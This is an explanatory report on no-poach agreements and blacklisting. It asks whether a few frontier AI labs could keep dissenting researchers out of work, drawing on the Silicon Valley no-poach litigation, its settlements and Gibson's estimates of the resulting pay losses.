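# No-poach agreements and the risk of blacklisting among a few AI employers

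## What are no-poach agreements and blacklists, and who employs frontier AI researchers?

A no-poach agreement is a promise between employers to limit recruiting or hiring of each other's workers. In blacklisting, several employers refuse work to a named person because of something that person said or did. A company joins a no-poach agreement to keep its staff, usually without paying them more, whereas a company that helps to blacklist someone does not want to keep that person and wants other companies not to hire them.

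The best-known recent no-poach agreements were among Apple, Google, Intel and other Silicon Valley firms between 2005 and 2009. Several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in the same part of California. There are few frontier labs, and some of their employees have publicly objected to what the labs do with the technology. Could the labs keep such a person out of frontier AI work altogether, with or without an agreement?

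### Promises between employers

No-poach agreements vary in reach. Under a no-cold-call agreement, firms do not approach each other's staff but may consider those who apply. Under a no-hire agreement, firms also reject applicants from each other's staff. A third kind, between these two, requires each firm to ask the other's permission before trying to hire its staff. This kind appears in the *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), issued by the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, which enforce American antitrust law. The two agencies care more about the substance of an agreement than its form. They treat a ban on cold calls as a no-poach agreement even where applicants remain free to move. In their view, an agreement can also be informal, unwritten or unspoken.

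A non-compete clause is a term in a worker's own contract that bars them from working for a rival for some time after leaving. The worker signs it and can show it to a lawyer before resigning. A no-poach agreement is made between employers, and the workers whose job prospects it limits may never learn that it exists.

### How a person can be shut out

Suppose a researcher named Joan Pike tests models for dangerous abilities at Lab A. She tells her managers that the company released a model before her team had finished its tests. They dismiss her concern, she raises it publicly, and she leaves. She then applies to Lab B and Lab C, and both turn her down.

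One possible explanation is that an executive at Lab A called counterparts at the other two labs, and all three labs agreed not to hire her. If they did so because she spoke out, this is a clear case of blacklisting.

The labs may also have rejected Joan without contacting each other. A manager at Lab B might have read an article about the dispute and decided that she would be difficult, and a manager at Lab C might have read the same article and decided the same. This is parallel refusal, in which several employers each decide alone not to hire the same person. The result is as bad for Joan as if the labs had conspired, and she may find it harder to challenge because there is no agreement to uncover.

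Now suppose Joan finds work elsewhere, and two years later Lab A has new management and advertises a job that suits her. She applies, but the hiring software flags her as ineligible because she is on Lab A's do-not-rehire list, its own record of former staff it will not take back. The list doesn't affect hiring at Lab B or Lab C unless someone passes the information on, for instance by telling a recruiter who calls for a reference that Lab A would not rehire her.

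In 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept a list of this last kind. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company has criteria for marking leavers ineligible for rehire, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta has an 'unheard of' block list for some ex-employees* (2025), but disputed a claim by former staff that a single manager could add a name in minutes. One engineer had applied for 20 jobs at Meta before learning they had been marked ineligible, according to Fortune (2025). It is unclear how common the practice is. The same article cited experts who think it is more common than people suppose, along with Reddit users who allege that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same, but this is thin evidence. An earlier Fortune article (2025) called such lists relatively rare and described them as a way to flag people whom a company may have dismissed for serious infractions.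 None of this coverage alleges that Meta shared its list with another employer.

Joan can't easily tell the explanations apart, because in every case she gets a polite rejection or no reply. Investigators have trouble too. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission consider circumstantial evidence, including parallel behaviour that demonstrates a shared understanding between companies. But two managers can behave in parallel because they read the same newspaper, without any shared understanding.

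### From a whole workforce to a single name

A no-poach agreement normally covers everyone at the partner firm, or everyone in certain jobs, so recruiters need to know only an applicant's current employer and sometimes their job. A blacklist covers particular people, so someone has to supply their names.

The permission rule shows how an agreement about a workforce could turn into a blacklist. Suppose Lab A and Lab B agree to ask each other's permission before making an offer to the other's staff. They want to avoid bidding wars, and Lab A usually lets people go. But Lab A now learns who is trying to leave and can block any of them. If Lab B wants to hire Joan, Lab A can refuse permission for her alone, without any new agreement between the two companies.

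Some no-poach agreements effectively lapse once a worker resigns, so Joan could free herself by quitting first. But the agencies' definition of a no-poach agreement covers promises about current, former and potential workers, and resigning would not help her if the agreement covers former workers. A no-cold-call agreement could hardly serve as a blacklist, since Joan is the one approaching the employer.

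Any of these arrangements hurts workers more when they have few alternatives. Having few alternatives also gives their employer market power, which economists also call "monopsony power". This is the ability to pay workers less than they are worth to the employer because they have few other places to go. Suppose Joan's work is worth $1 million a year to any lab. If ten labs want her, their offers will rise towards $1 million and Lab A will have to keep up. If her only other option is a university post at $150,000, Lab A can keep her by paying somewhat more than $150,000.

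Employers can have such power even over highly paid staff. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards. To judge whether the company has such power over their pay, we would need to compare what they cost with what they are worth to the company, which the accounts don't show. The power can also affect more than pay, because someone who would struggle to find an equivalent job has a reason to put up with long hours or keep an objection private.

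### Dissenters and whistleblowers

A dissenter is an employee who objects to an employer's conduct, inside the company or in public, whether or not the law protects the objection. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or danger they learned about at work to someone who can act on it, and many people are only one of the two.

In April 2026, Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, by the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), recounts that more than 580 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, attacked the contract's wording in public posts. Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's safety team for over two years, resigned in June after months of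 arguing against the deal internally. These employees objected to a decision they thought was bad and were not exposing a hidden one. Nolan does not allege that Google punished them for objecting or that any other lab turned them away.

Joan Pike would be a dissenter if she complained at a staff meeting that Lab A releases models too quickly, and a whistleblower if she took the unfinished test results to a regulator. Legal protection depends partly on what a person reported and to whom, so the law may protect her as a whistleblower but not as a dissenter. A recruiter at Lab B has little reason to care about the difference and may see her as a potential problem in either case.

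Retaliation is harm done to workers because they reported a problem or objected to it. It usually comes from the employer they objected to, as a dismissal, a poor review or a lost bonus. Blacklisting is retaliation that hurts a worker's chances when they apply for their next job.

### The employers

There is no agreed count of frontier labs. *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes computing power figures for five leading labs and a separate study of six leading AI firms in China. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies, which the table below lists.

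The headcount figures are even rougher. Anthropic's comes from its share-listing document, as summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. OpenAI's comes from a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources, which Tetley (2026) relayed. The two estimates for Google DeepMind come from the technology news site The Information and from *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, a page by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs.

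| Frontier lab | Main base | Recent headcount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | About 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan for about 8,000 by the end of the year | Tetley |
| OpenAI's British arm | Britain | 110 on average in 2025 (may overlap with the figure above) | Ingham |
| Anthropic | United States | 5,300 at the end of September 2026 | Nolan |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | 5,600 in September 2025, or about 4,000 in March 2026 | The Information; Revelio Labs |
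| Meta, xAI | United States | – | |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | China | – | |
| Mistral | France | – | |

The DeepMind estimates probably differ because they count different groups of employees. The Information counted everyone under the lab's then chief executive, including teams Google had moved into the lab, such as the Gemini chatbot team. Revelio Labs counted employees of DeepMind Technologies Ltd. Comparisons between labs have a similar weakness. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees hold support jobs whose equivalents at Google may not count as AI staff.

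Fewer people have the relevant skills than these totals suggest. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The figure leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may be too low because Zeki relied on public information. Only some of those 20,900 people have trained a frontier model.

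A researcher in the United States or Britain who does not want to move to China can choose from six of the nine companies, or five if they also rule out moving to France. The choice is narrower still within Britain. DeepMind began in London and keeps a large office there, though three of its engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputes this.

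Many employers outside the frontier labs hire AI researchers. Startups founded by former DeepMind staff include Ineffable Intelligence in London, Reflection AI, and Discovery Loop, whose founders left Google in August 2026. Sakana AI in Japan and Sarvam AI in India are also recruiting. Among the large technology companies, Microsoft hires AI researchers away from DeepMind, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use, competes with DeepMind for robotics specialists. Governments run technical bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour. Nonprofits such as Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute also employ researchers, as do universities.

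Some of these employers depend on the labs. An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent. Nolan reported from the listing document that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies also compete with Anthropic for customers. Such ties might make an outside employer hesitate to hire someone a lab dislikes, though this is only a possibility.

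### Work that only a frontier lab can offer

The obstacle to training a frontier model is cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, which is a huge sum for a new company but would cover about ten days of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

Some safety research can be done outside the frontier developers. Anyone with enough hardware, such as a university group, can study how an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained numbers that make it run) represents ideas, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, on Epoch AI's measure, so outsiders who want full access to a model's workings must study a less capable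 one. Published papers do not close this gap. In 2025, DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that it considered strategically sensitive, as Nolan notes.

Other tasks almost always require working at the company. Employees can examine a model during training, see the data that went into it and watch how the lab uses it before release. They can also argue against a launch before it happens. Outsiders can do some of this, but only when a lab invites them and on its terms. A researcher whom no frontier lab will hire could still work in AI, perhaps for good pay, but would lose the chance to shape the next model and to notice when something has gone wrong with it.

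## How did the Silicon Valley no-poach agreements work?

From about 2005 to 2009, seven California companies had six no-poach agreements, each between two of the companies. The seven were Apple, Google, the chipmaker Intel, the software companies Adobe and Intuit, and the film studios Pixar and Lucasfilm. Senior executives made the agreements and generally kept them secret from the staff whose prospects they affected.

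Many of the details are public because former employees sued in 2011 and their lawyers obtained thousands of pages of internal documents. Lucy Koh, the federal judge in the case, quoted many of the internal emails in her rulings. Koh (2013), in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, traced how the agreements began. Koh (2014), in a later ruling under the same title, set out the evidence against Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe.

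### The six agreements

The oldest agreement arose after George Lucas, who ran Lucasfilm, sold its computer division to Steve Jobs in the mid-1980s. Jobs renamed the division Pixar. Lucas did not want the two companies to outbid each other for staff, and Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, agreed that they would not. Lucas later testified that Lucasfilm's profit margins were too thin for a bidding war.

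According to Koh, the two studios promised not to cold-call each other's employees. Each would also notify the other when it made an offer to one of the other's employees, even if that person had applied unprompted. The offer would be final, even if the current employer responded with more money.

Suppose Lucasfilm offers a Pixar animator $100,000 and tells Pixar about the offer. Pixar responds with $101,000, knowing that Lucasfilm will not go higher. The animator can still change jobs but can't use Pixar's counteroffer to get more money from Lucasfilm.

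Koh wrote that Jobs, who also ran Apple, expanded the arrangement to include Apple and companies that competed with it for staff. The U.S. Justice Department challenged five of the resulting agreements in *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010) and the one between Lucasfilm and Pixar in a separate case. For most of the five, the department alleged only that the agreement began "no later than" a certain date, and emails from the employees' lawsuit often predate it.

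| Agreement | Start, as alleged by the Department of Justice | Earlier history, from Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | Separate case | Began after the sale in the mid-1980s |
| Apple and Google | No later than 2006 | Emails about the agreement date from 18 February 2005 |
| Apple and Adobe | No later than May 2005 | The chief executives settled the terms on 26 May 2005 |
| Apple and Pixar | No later than April 2007 | Pixar was asking Jobs's permission to hire Apple staff by 2004 |
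| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | A narrower version covered 18 Intuit employees from April 2006 |
| Google and Intel | No later than September 2007 | Intel was on Google's do-not-call list in 2005 |

The department described all five as no-cold-call agreements. Four bound both companies, while the fifth barred Google from approaching Intuit's staff but left Intuit free to approach Google's. None was limited by place, job, product or duration, so they covered receptionists as well as the software engineers the companies wanted to keep.

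Koh also described arrangements outside the six agreements. Apple and Intel agreed not to hire top talent, especially technical staff, from each other, and in October 2008 Intel promised not to pursue Pixar's employees.

### The executives who connected the companies

Four men were central to many of the no-poach agreements. Jobs was chief executive of Apple and had held the same post at Pixar. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google. Paul Otellini was chief executive of Intel and sat on Google's board. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, was co-lead director of Apple and advised Google.

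Koh found that Jobs or Campbell had personally made or helped to arrange each of the six agreements. Campbell was the go-between for the agreement between Apple and Google, which Google's directors then discussed at board meetings that Campbell and Otellini attended. Google added Intel to its do-not-call list after Otellini talked with Schmidt and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Campbell later persuaded Google to add all of Intuit, whose board he chaired.

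The executives therefore knew about agreements that their own companies had not joined. Brin and Schmidt both testified that they would have told Otellini about Google's agreement with Apple. Schmidt also thought it "fair to extrapolate" from what he knew of Jobs that Jobs had made similar agreements with others.

This mattered in court because the employees alleged a single conspiracy among all seven companies, while the companies replied that the agreements were unrelated. The lawsuit concerned agreements between only six of the 21 possible pairs of companies. Adobe and Google, for example, had no agreement with each other, but Google had a record of the exact percentage by which Adobe planned to raise its merit pay. Adobe also had no agreement with Intuit, but the two exchanged confidential pay information. Koh thought direct competitors would be unlikely to share such information unless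 they were part of a wider understanding.

### From a complaint to a dismissal

Enforcement often began when one chief executive complained to another. In February 2005, Jobs learned that Google was recruiting from the team that made Safari, Apple's web browser. He called Brin, who told colleagues that Jobs had threatened "war" if Google hired a single member of the team. Brin asked Google's senior managers to make no new offers to Apple staff until they had discussed the matter. Campbell soon told Jobs that Schmidt had stepped in and stopped all recruiting from Apple.

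Apple reciprocated the same day. Its head of human resources, Danielle Lambert, told recruiters to add Google to their "hands-off" list and to let her know if they heard of Google breaching the agreement by recruiting from Apple.

Three months later Jobs complained to Bruce Chizen, the chief executive of Adobe. Chizen thought their no-poach agreement covered only senior staff, and proposed keeping it that way. Jobs replied that he would then tell his recruiters they could approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen gave in at once and offered to extend the agreement to all employees of both companies. He had feared that if Adobe refused, Jobs would go after its best Mac specialists with "extraordinary packages".

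Recruiters had to know about the agreements between chief executives to follow them, and Google had as many as 800 recruiters at the time. Its recruiting director, Arnnon Geshuri, was responsible for turning the company's special agreements into a formal do-not-call list. Schmidt approved the draft with the words "This looks very good." Adobe also kept a list of companies that were "off limits", and by the summer of 2009 Apple's list included all six of the other companies in the lawsuit.

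Google's list also included the biotechnology company Genentech and the online businesses PayPal and eBay. An entry on the list does not prove an agreement, because a company can decide by itself not to recruit another's staff. The eBay entry is suggestive, though, because Google added it about a year after Meg Whitman, then eBay's chief executive, called Schmidt to complain that Google was "driving up salaries across the board" in Silicon Valley.

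When a company suspected a breach, the other company investigated its own recruiters. In 2006 Jobs told Schmidt he had heard that Google's new mobile phone software group was recruiting relentlessly from Apple's iPod team. Schmidt passed the complaint on, and Geshuri produced a detailed report that found no breach. The Department of Justice alleged that Google investigated complaints from Apple in February 2006 and March 2007 and reported its findings to Apple. Google also investigated Intuit's complaints and told Intuit each time that it had kept to the agreement.

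In September 2007 Otellini used the same channel after an Intel employee told him that Intel was losing many people to Google. He forwarded the message to Schmidt and asked for help. Schmidt's recruiting team prepared a report, and the next day Schmidt promised to fire any recruiter who had called into Intel.

The promise was credible because Google had already dismissed a recruiter for breaking the rules. Earlier in 2007, the recruiter, who worked for Google's engineering team, had contacted an Apple employee. Jobs forwarded the recruiter's message to Schmidt and wrote that he "would be very pleased" if Google stopped doing this. Google dismissed the recruiter within the hour to make a "public example" that would deter others. Schmidt apologised to Jobs and told him about the dismissal. Jobs forwarded the apology to an Apple human resources official, adding only a smiley face.

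Schmidt also told Campbell that he had ordered another recruiter fired for approaching an eBay executive. Koh counted at least two such dismissals at Google.

The executives knew that written records of the agreements were a legal risk. When Shona Brown, a senior Google manager, asked Schmidt whether he minded sharing information about the do-not-call list with competitors, he replied that he preferred to do it by word of mouth. "I don't want to create a paper trail," he wrote, because it could lead to a lawsuit. Otellini told a colleague that he and Schmidt had shaken hands on their agreement but signed nothing, and that he did not want many people to know about it.

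The Department of Justice alleged that Pixar executives, by contrast, told human resources staff to keep a paper trail in case Apple accused Pixar of breaking the agreement. The trail would show that any Apple employee who applied to Pixar had done so without encouragement.

Schmidt and Otellini wrote in emails that they preferred secrecy, and the employees' lawyers later obtained those emails. More careful executives could have made the same arrangement by phone and left far less evidence.

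### Applicants who needed permission

Some of the companies went beyond a ban on cold calls and consulted each other about people who had applied by themselves.

Pixar was the most cautious. Koh found that by 2004 Pixar was asking Jobs's permission before making an offer to any Apple employee, whether or not it had approached that person first. It felt it had to ask him even about an administrative assistant. Catmull thought this caution mattered most for technical staff, and told a colleague that the key was "to stay away from the engineers."

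In another case, an Apple employee applied to Pixar for a job as a test automation engineer. Pixar turned the applicant down, and Catmull told Jobs. Several months later the applicant contacted Pixar again. The applicant had received another offer and still planned to leave Apple. Catmull asked Jobs whether he would object if Pixar talked to the applicant, and Jobs gave permission. Apple was going to lose the employee anyway, so Jobs had little to gain by refusing.

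Other companies had similar rules. According to an internal Intel document, if a Pixar employee applied without encouragement, a senior Intel executive would ask Pixar's chief executive to approve the hire. In 2006 Campbell agreed with a Google executive that Google should call Otellini before making an offer to an Intel employee, even if the employee had approached Google first. Otellini forwarded that exchange to Intel's head of human resources and asked her not to pass it on.

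In these cases, some employees who applied directly to another company still needed their current employer's consent, so it is hard to separate no-cold-call agreements from permission rules. An employee who read the Justice Department's description might not have realized that the agreements could also affect direct applications.

### Google's abandoned Paris office

In 2006 Google planned to open an engineering centre in Paris. It wanted to hire the engineer Jean-Marie Hullot, and a Google executive asked Jobs whether it could make Hullot an offer. Koh could not tell from the evidence whether Hullot still worked for Apple at that point.

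Jobs did not reply promptly, so the Google executive turned to Campbell. The executive thought Jobs would probably return a call from Campbell, whom the executive described as a board member at both companies. (Koh described Campbell as an adviser to Google.) Campbell contacted Jobs, who wrote to the executive the same day to ask what Hullot would be working on. The answer satisfied Jobs, and he said the hire would be fine.

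Two weeks later, Hullot and the Google executive asked Jobs about four more engineers, all former colleagues of Hullot's at Apple. Three had already left the company and the fourth had given notice. This time Jobs replied quickly. "We'd strongly prefer that you not hire these guys," he wrote.

Google gave up both the hires and the office. The executive told Jobs that he and Hullot had decided against opening the office because of Jobs's "strong preference", and forwarded the exchange to Campbell and Google's co-founders, Brin and Larry Page.

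The Paris case is the closest the court record comes to a veto over named people. Google wanted to hire four specific people and gave them up because an executive at another company objected. Most of the enforcement covered whole workforces, such as the rule that recruiters could not call anyone at Apple.

Three of the four had left Apple, so a promise not to cold-call its staff did not cover them, but resigning had not freed them either. Koh could not identify any contractual power Jobs had over Google's decision. He did have a working relationship with Google's leaders, and they had reason to expect trouble if they ignored him, because he had threatened war over his browser team the previous year.

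Neither order gives Jobs's reason, but he may have wanted to keep a ready-made team of three engineers away from a competitor, or to discourage other Apple engineers from following them. He could not have been trying to keep the three at Apple, though that may have been his aim with the applicant to Pixar.

But the episode was not blacklisting in the sense used in this report, because nothing in Koh's account indicates that the four engineers had criticised Apple, reported wrongdoing or quarrelled with Jobs. Jobs asked what Hullot would be working on, which suggests that his concern was commercial. Only one employer turned the engineers away, and the evidence does not show that Apple asked any other company to reject them.

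However, the same method would work against a dissenter such as the imaginary Joan Pike. A reply like the one Jobs sent would stop Lab B from hiring her if Lab B cared more about its relationship with Lab A than about hiring her.

### Two companies that refused

Jobs also sought an agreement with Palm, a maker of handheld computers and phones, but Palm did not agree. On 22 August 2007, after several employees had moved between Apple and Palm, he called Palm's chief executive, Edward Colligan, and proposed that neither company hire the other's employees. This no-hire agreement would have been broader than the bans on cold calls that Apple had with other companies. Jobs suggested that if Palm refused, it could face lawsuits over Apple's many patents.

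Colligan turned him down in writing. He called the proposal "not only wrong" but "likely illegal", and said he could not deny people a job at Palm just because they worked for Apple. He said Palm had its own patents to use in a legal fight, but thought a lawsuit would help neither company and would not stop people from moving.

Jobs replied that this was "not satisfactory to Apple". Colligan had said they would both end up paying lawyers a lot of money, and Jobs reminded him that Apple had far more money. He advised Colligan to look at Apple's patents before making a final decision. Colligan still did not agree and had no further contact with Jobs about the proposal.

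Colligan's email is evidence of what an executive could have known in 2007. He thought the proposal was probably illegal as soon as he heard it. Schmidt's worry about leaving a paper trail suggests that he also saw a legal risk.

Facebook, then a much younger company, also refused to join. Google was losing staff to it, and in 2007 Brin told colleagues that Facebook was creating "a real retention problem". A month later he announced that Google would make a counteroffer within one hour to any employee with an offer from Facebook.

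In March 2008, Geshuri discovered that Facebook was cold-calling the Google engineers who kept its websites running. He suggested that Google ask Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, to stop, and possibly propose a mutual do-not-call agreement. Google could also offer the engineers more to stay, or it could recruit aggressively from Facebook in return. Campbell favoured a truce and asked who should contact Sandberg or Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but Facebook refused.

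Google therefore had to compete with Facebook for staff. In 2010, after losing a significant number of employees to Facebook, it studied how Facebook was recruiting them. A month after the study began, Google raised the base salary of all its salaried staff by 10% and gave every employee a $1,000 bonus, in a package it called the "Big Bang". Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's human resources, said the company was responding to rising departures. He added that start-ups lacked the cash to match the increase and that big companies worried too much about keeping pay consistent internally.

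The employees' lawyers used the increase to argue that recruiting by one rival could raise pay across a whole company, including for people who never received a call. Bock's explanation supports that argument. But the increase came after the Justice Department had begun investigating the agreements, so competition from Facebook may not have been the only new pressure on Google. One pay rise also can't show how much the agreements had cost workers in earlier years.

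### The lawsuits and settlements

The Justice Department investigated the companies' recruiting in 2009 and 2010. On 24 September 2010 it filed a civil complaint against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, alleging that the agreements were per se illegal, meaning unlawful by their nature. It filed a proposed settlement the same day. Lucasfilm settled separately on similar terms.

A court approved the settlement with the six companies on 17 March 2011. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment*, the companies did not admit to breaking the law, and the court did not hear evidence or decide any disputed facts. They promised not to make or enforce any agreement that restricted them from competing for another employer's staff, with exceptions for cases such as mergers and joint projects. They also had to brief the relevant managers every year, report any violations,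 and let the department inspect their records.

The judgment would expire after five years, in March 2016, unless it was extended. Under it, a company could still decide on its own to reject applicants from another company, provided that it did not ask or pressure anyone else to do the same. The judgment gave the employees no money.

Siddharth Hariharan, a software engineer who had worked at Lucasfilm, filed the first employee lawsuit over the agreements in May 2011. Four other engineers soon filed similar suits, and the court combined them. The engineers wanted to represent everyone the agreements had affected. Judge Lucy Koh at first refused because she doubted they could prove harm to so many people with the same evidence. In October 2013 she allowed a narrower case on behalf of about 60,000 technical employees.

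By then Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit had agreed to pay a total of $20 million. The other four companies agreed to pay $324.5 million in April 2014, one month before the trial was due to start. Michael Devine, one of the engineers representing the group, objected that this was too little. Each employee would have received about $3,750 on average after legal fees and other costs.

Koh agreed with Devine and rejected the settlement in August 2014. She compared it with the earlier $20 million settlement, paid by three companies that had accounted for 5% of the group's total pay. The remaining four had accounted for 95%, so at the same rate they would owe 19 times as much, or $380 million. The companies suggested counting employees instead, which would have lowered the figure to $230 million, but Koh pointed out that both settlements used pay to divide the money among employees.

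She also thought the employees' position had improved since the first settlements. They now had permission to sue as a group, and the companies had failed to get the case dismissed before trial. The employees' economist estimated their lost pay at $3.05 billion. If a jury had accepted that figure, antitrust law would have tripled it to more than $9 billion.

The employees' lawyers had reasons to settle for less. At trial, they would have had to convince a jury that the six agreements formed one conspiracy and defend their estimate of lost pay against the companies' six economists. They also feared that jurors would have little sympathy for well-paid technology workers whose pay had risen during a weak economy. Koh accepted that the risks were substantial but did not think they justified the discount.

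The companies also defended the agreements on the merits, though this defence never reached a jury. They argued that the agreements supported joint projects, on which businesses might reasonably promise not to take each other's staff. Koh found no document connecting the agreements with any such project, and Chizen testified that Adobe's agreement with Apple was not limited to the two companies' joint projects.

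After Koh's refusal, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe raised their offer by $90.5 million to $415 million. Koh (2015) gave final approval on 2 September. She said the amount "should send a strong message to defendants," according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google to Pay $415 Million in No-Poach Case* (2015). Including the earlier $20 million, the seven companies paid $435 million, or about 14% of the economist's estimate of lost pay before any tripling of damages.

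No court ruled on liability at trial. The emails are on record, and Lucasfilm acknowledged in its answer to the lawsuit that it had a general understanding with Pixar about cold calls. Koh wrote that there was ample evidence of a single conspiracy, but she was deciding whether the case could go to a jury and whether a settlement was fair. The claims that all seven companies had conspired together and that they had broken the law remained allegations.

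## What did the agreements cost workers, and how is that known?

The best available estimate is that the agreements cut salaries at the companies involved by 5.6% on average. A rival's recruiter would never have called most of the workers who lost money, so the estimate makes sense only if a ban on calls can lower those workers' pay too.

### How one call can raise many salaries

Edward Leamer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained how this could happen in expert evidence for the employees, which Koh summarised in another 2014 ruling. Recruiters especially value people who are not looking for a job, because they see them as better qualified and more reliable. These people often don't know what other companies would pay them, since finding out takes time and effort, so they may never learn that they are underpaid unless a recruiter cold-calls them. An engineer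 on $110,000 who hears from a recruiter that a rival would pay $125,000 can leave or ask her manager for more.

Suppose her manager matches the $125,000. Colleagues who do the same work for $110,000 may find out and resent it, so the company has a reason to raise their pay too. Leamer argued that a sensible employer would raise pay before the calls came, so even the threat of cold calls pushes pay up. The companies also set salary ranges by job title and grade, which left managers little room to pay one person differently. Leamer calculated that factors such as age, job title, location and length of service accounted for about 90% of the differences in pay between employees.

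The companies' expert disagreed, arguing in *Expert Report of Professor Kevin M. Murphy* (Murphy, 2012) that whether the agreements had harmed someone, and by how much, depended more on individual circumstances than on common factors. A rigid pay structure does leave room for doubt, because salaries may rise together due to a good year rather than because one raise leads to others.

### Gibson's comparison

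Matthew Gibson, an economist at Williams College, used data from outside the companies to test how the agreements affected pay. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) estimated that they lowered pay by 5.6%, and the version published in the *Economic Journal* in 2025 reported the same figure.

The data came from Glassdoor, a website where workers report their own salaries along with their employer, job title, location and experience. Gibson used reports from full-time staff in the computer, internet and film industries. He compared eight companies that had no-poach agreements (the seven from the lawsuit, plus eBay) with other companies in the same industries. Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco appeared most often in the comparison group.

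Gibson needed a date when the agreements changed for reasons unrelated to pay. He used their end in 2009, because the companies did not choose when the Justice Department would investigate. The start dates were unsuitable because the companies chose them, and may have done so when salaries were already rising.

His method, difference-in-differences, compares how much pay rose at companies with no-poach agreements, once those agreements ended, with how much it rose at companies without them. Suppose that engineers at a company with the agreements earn $100,000 in 2009 and $116,000 by 2012, while engineers at a company without them earn $90,000 and then $100,000. The second company's $10,000 increase is an estimate of how much pay would have risen at the first company anyway. Subtracting it from the first company's $16,000 increase leaves $6,000, which the method attributes to the end of the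 agreements. Comparing the two companies only in 2009 would suggest that the agreements did no harm, because the first company always paid more.

Gibson compared percentage changes in pay for people with the same job titles at firms inside and outside the agreements. If demand for software engineers rose everywhere, their pay would rise by the same percentage in both groups and the increase would cancel out.

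Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, estimated that salaries at the eight companies were about 5% below those of the comparison group while the agreements lasted. They began to catch up after 2009 and had caught up by 2012.

Stock bonuses fell by much more than salaries, by about 48% according to IZA's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022), a summary from a labour economics institute in Bonn. This number is less reliable than the salary figure because Glassdoor does not require users to report bonuses. An early draft of *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2019) noted that 66% of the Glassdoor reports included some pay beyond salary, compared with 93% in the companies' own records.

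Workers were also less satisfied. On Glassdoor's five-star scale, they rated pay and benefits about 0.2 stars lower during the agreements and career opportunities about 0.1 stars lower. Their ratings of senior leadership hardly changed. Gibson took this as a sign that most workers did not know about the agreements, since they would probably have rated their leaders lower if they had.

### The total loss

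Gibson estimated the total loss using Leamer's figures of 109,048 affected employees and $52 billion in pay. If that pay was 5.6% less than the employees would otherwise have earned, their full pay would have been about $55.1 billion, so they lost about $3.1 billion. The Upjohn Institute, the employment research body that funded the study, gives the same total in its summary, *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, or around $28,000 per worker over five years. The total loss is about seven times the $435 million the companies paid in settlements.

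The two amounts don't cover quite the same people, because the 109,048 employees include many outside the technical group that Koh allowed to sue together. When Gibson counted only technical and creative staff in the 2019 draft, the loss came to $2.2 billion, still about five times what the companies paid. But all of these totals leave out lost bonuses and the time people wasted applying to companies that would not hire them.

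### Why the figures changed between drafts

Gibson worked on the study for several years, and news coverage and summaries quote different versions.

| Version | Reduction in salary | Reduction in stock bonuses | Total lost salary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | 2.6% per agreement | 21% per agreement | $2.85 billion | Gibson |
| 2021 brief | About 5% | About 40% | $2.74 billion | Gibson |
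| 2022 summary | 4.8% | About 48% | $2.56 billion | IZA |
| Final version | 5.6% | Lower, by an amount the abstract does not give | At least $3.1 billion | Gibson; Upjohn Institute |

The biggest difference between Gibson's 2019 figure and those in later versions is what they measure. The 2019 figure is the effect of one agreement, but the average worker in the data was subject to about two, so the combined effect is 5.2%. The later versions give the average effect of all the agreements together.

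The other changes are small compared with the uncertainty in any one version. In conference slides, Gibson gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for the 2.6% figure. For a worker subject to two agreements, this implies a 95% range for the pay loss of about 2% to almost 9%. The data are good evidence that the agreements lowered pay, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 5% loss from a 6% loss.

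### What could bias the estimate

The 5.6% estimate may be too low, partly because Gibson's 2019 draft treated 2010 and 2011 as free of the agreements, when salaries at the eight companies were still catching up. This understates the contrast with the earlier years.

The agreements may also have held down pay at the comparison companies. If Apple and Google stop bidding for each other's engineers, Microsoft can keep its own engineers for less. *No-Poach Agreements* (Gottfries and Jarosch, 2026) studies this effect in a theoretical model. When two of ten employers agreed not to poach from each other, pay fell by almost 5% across the whole market, including at the eight with no agreement. Some comparison companies may also have had agreements. *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, notes that civil lawsuits implicated several dozen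 more firms.

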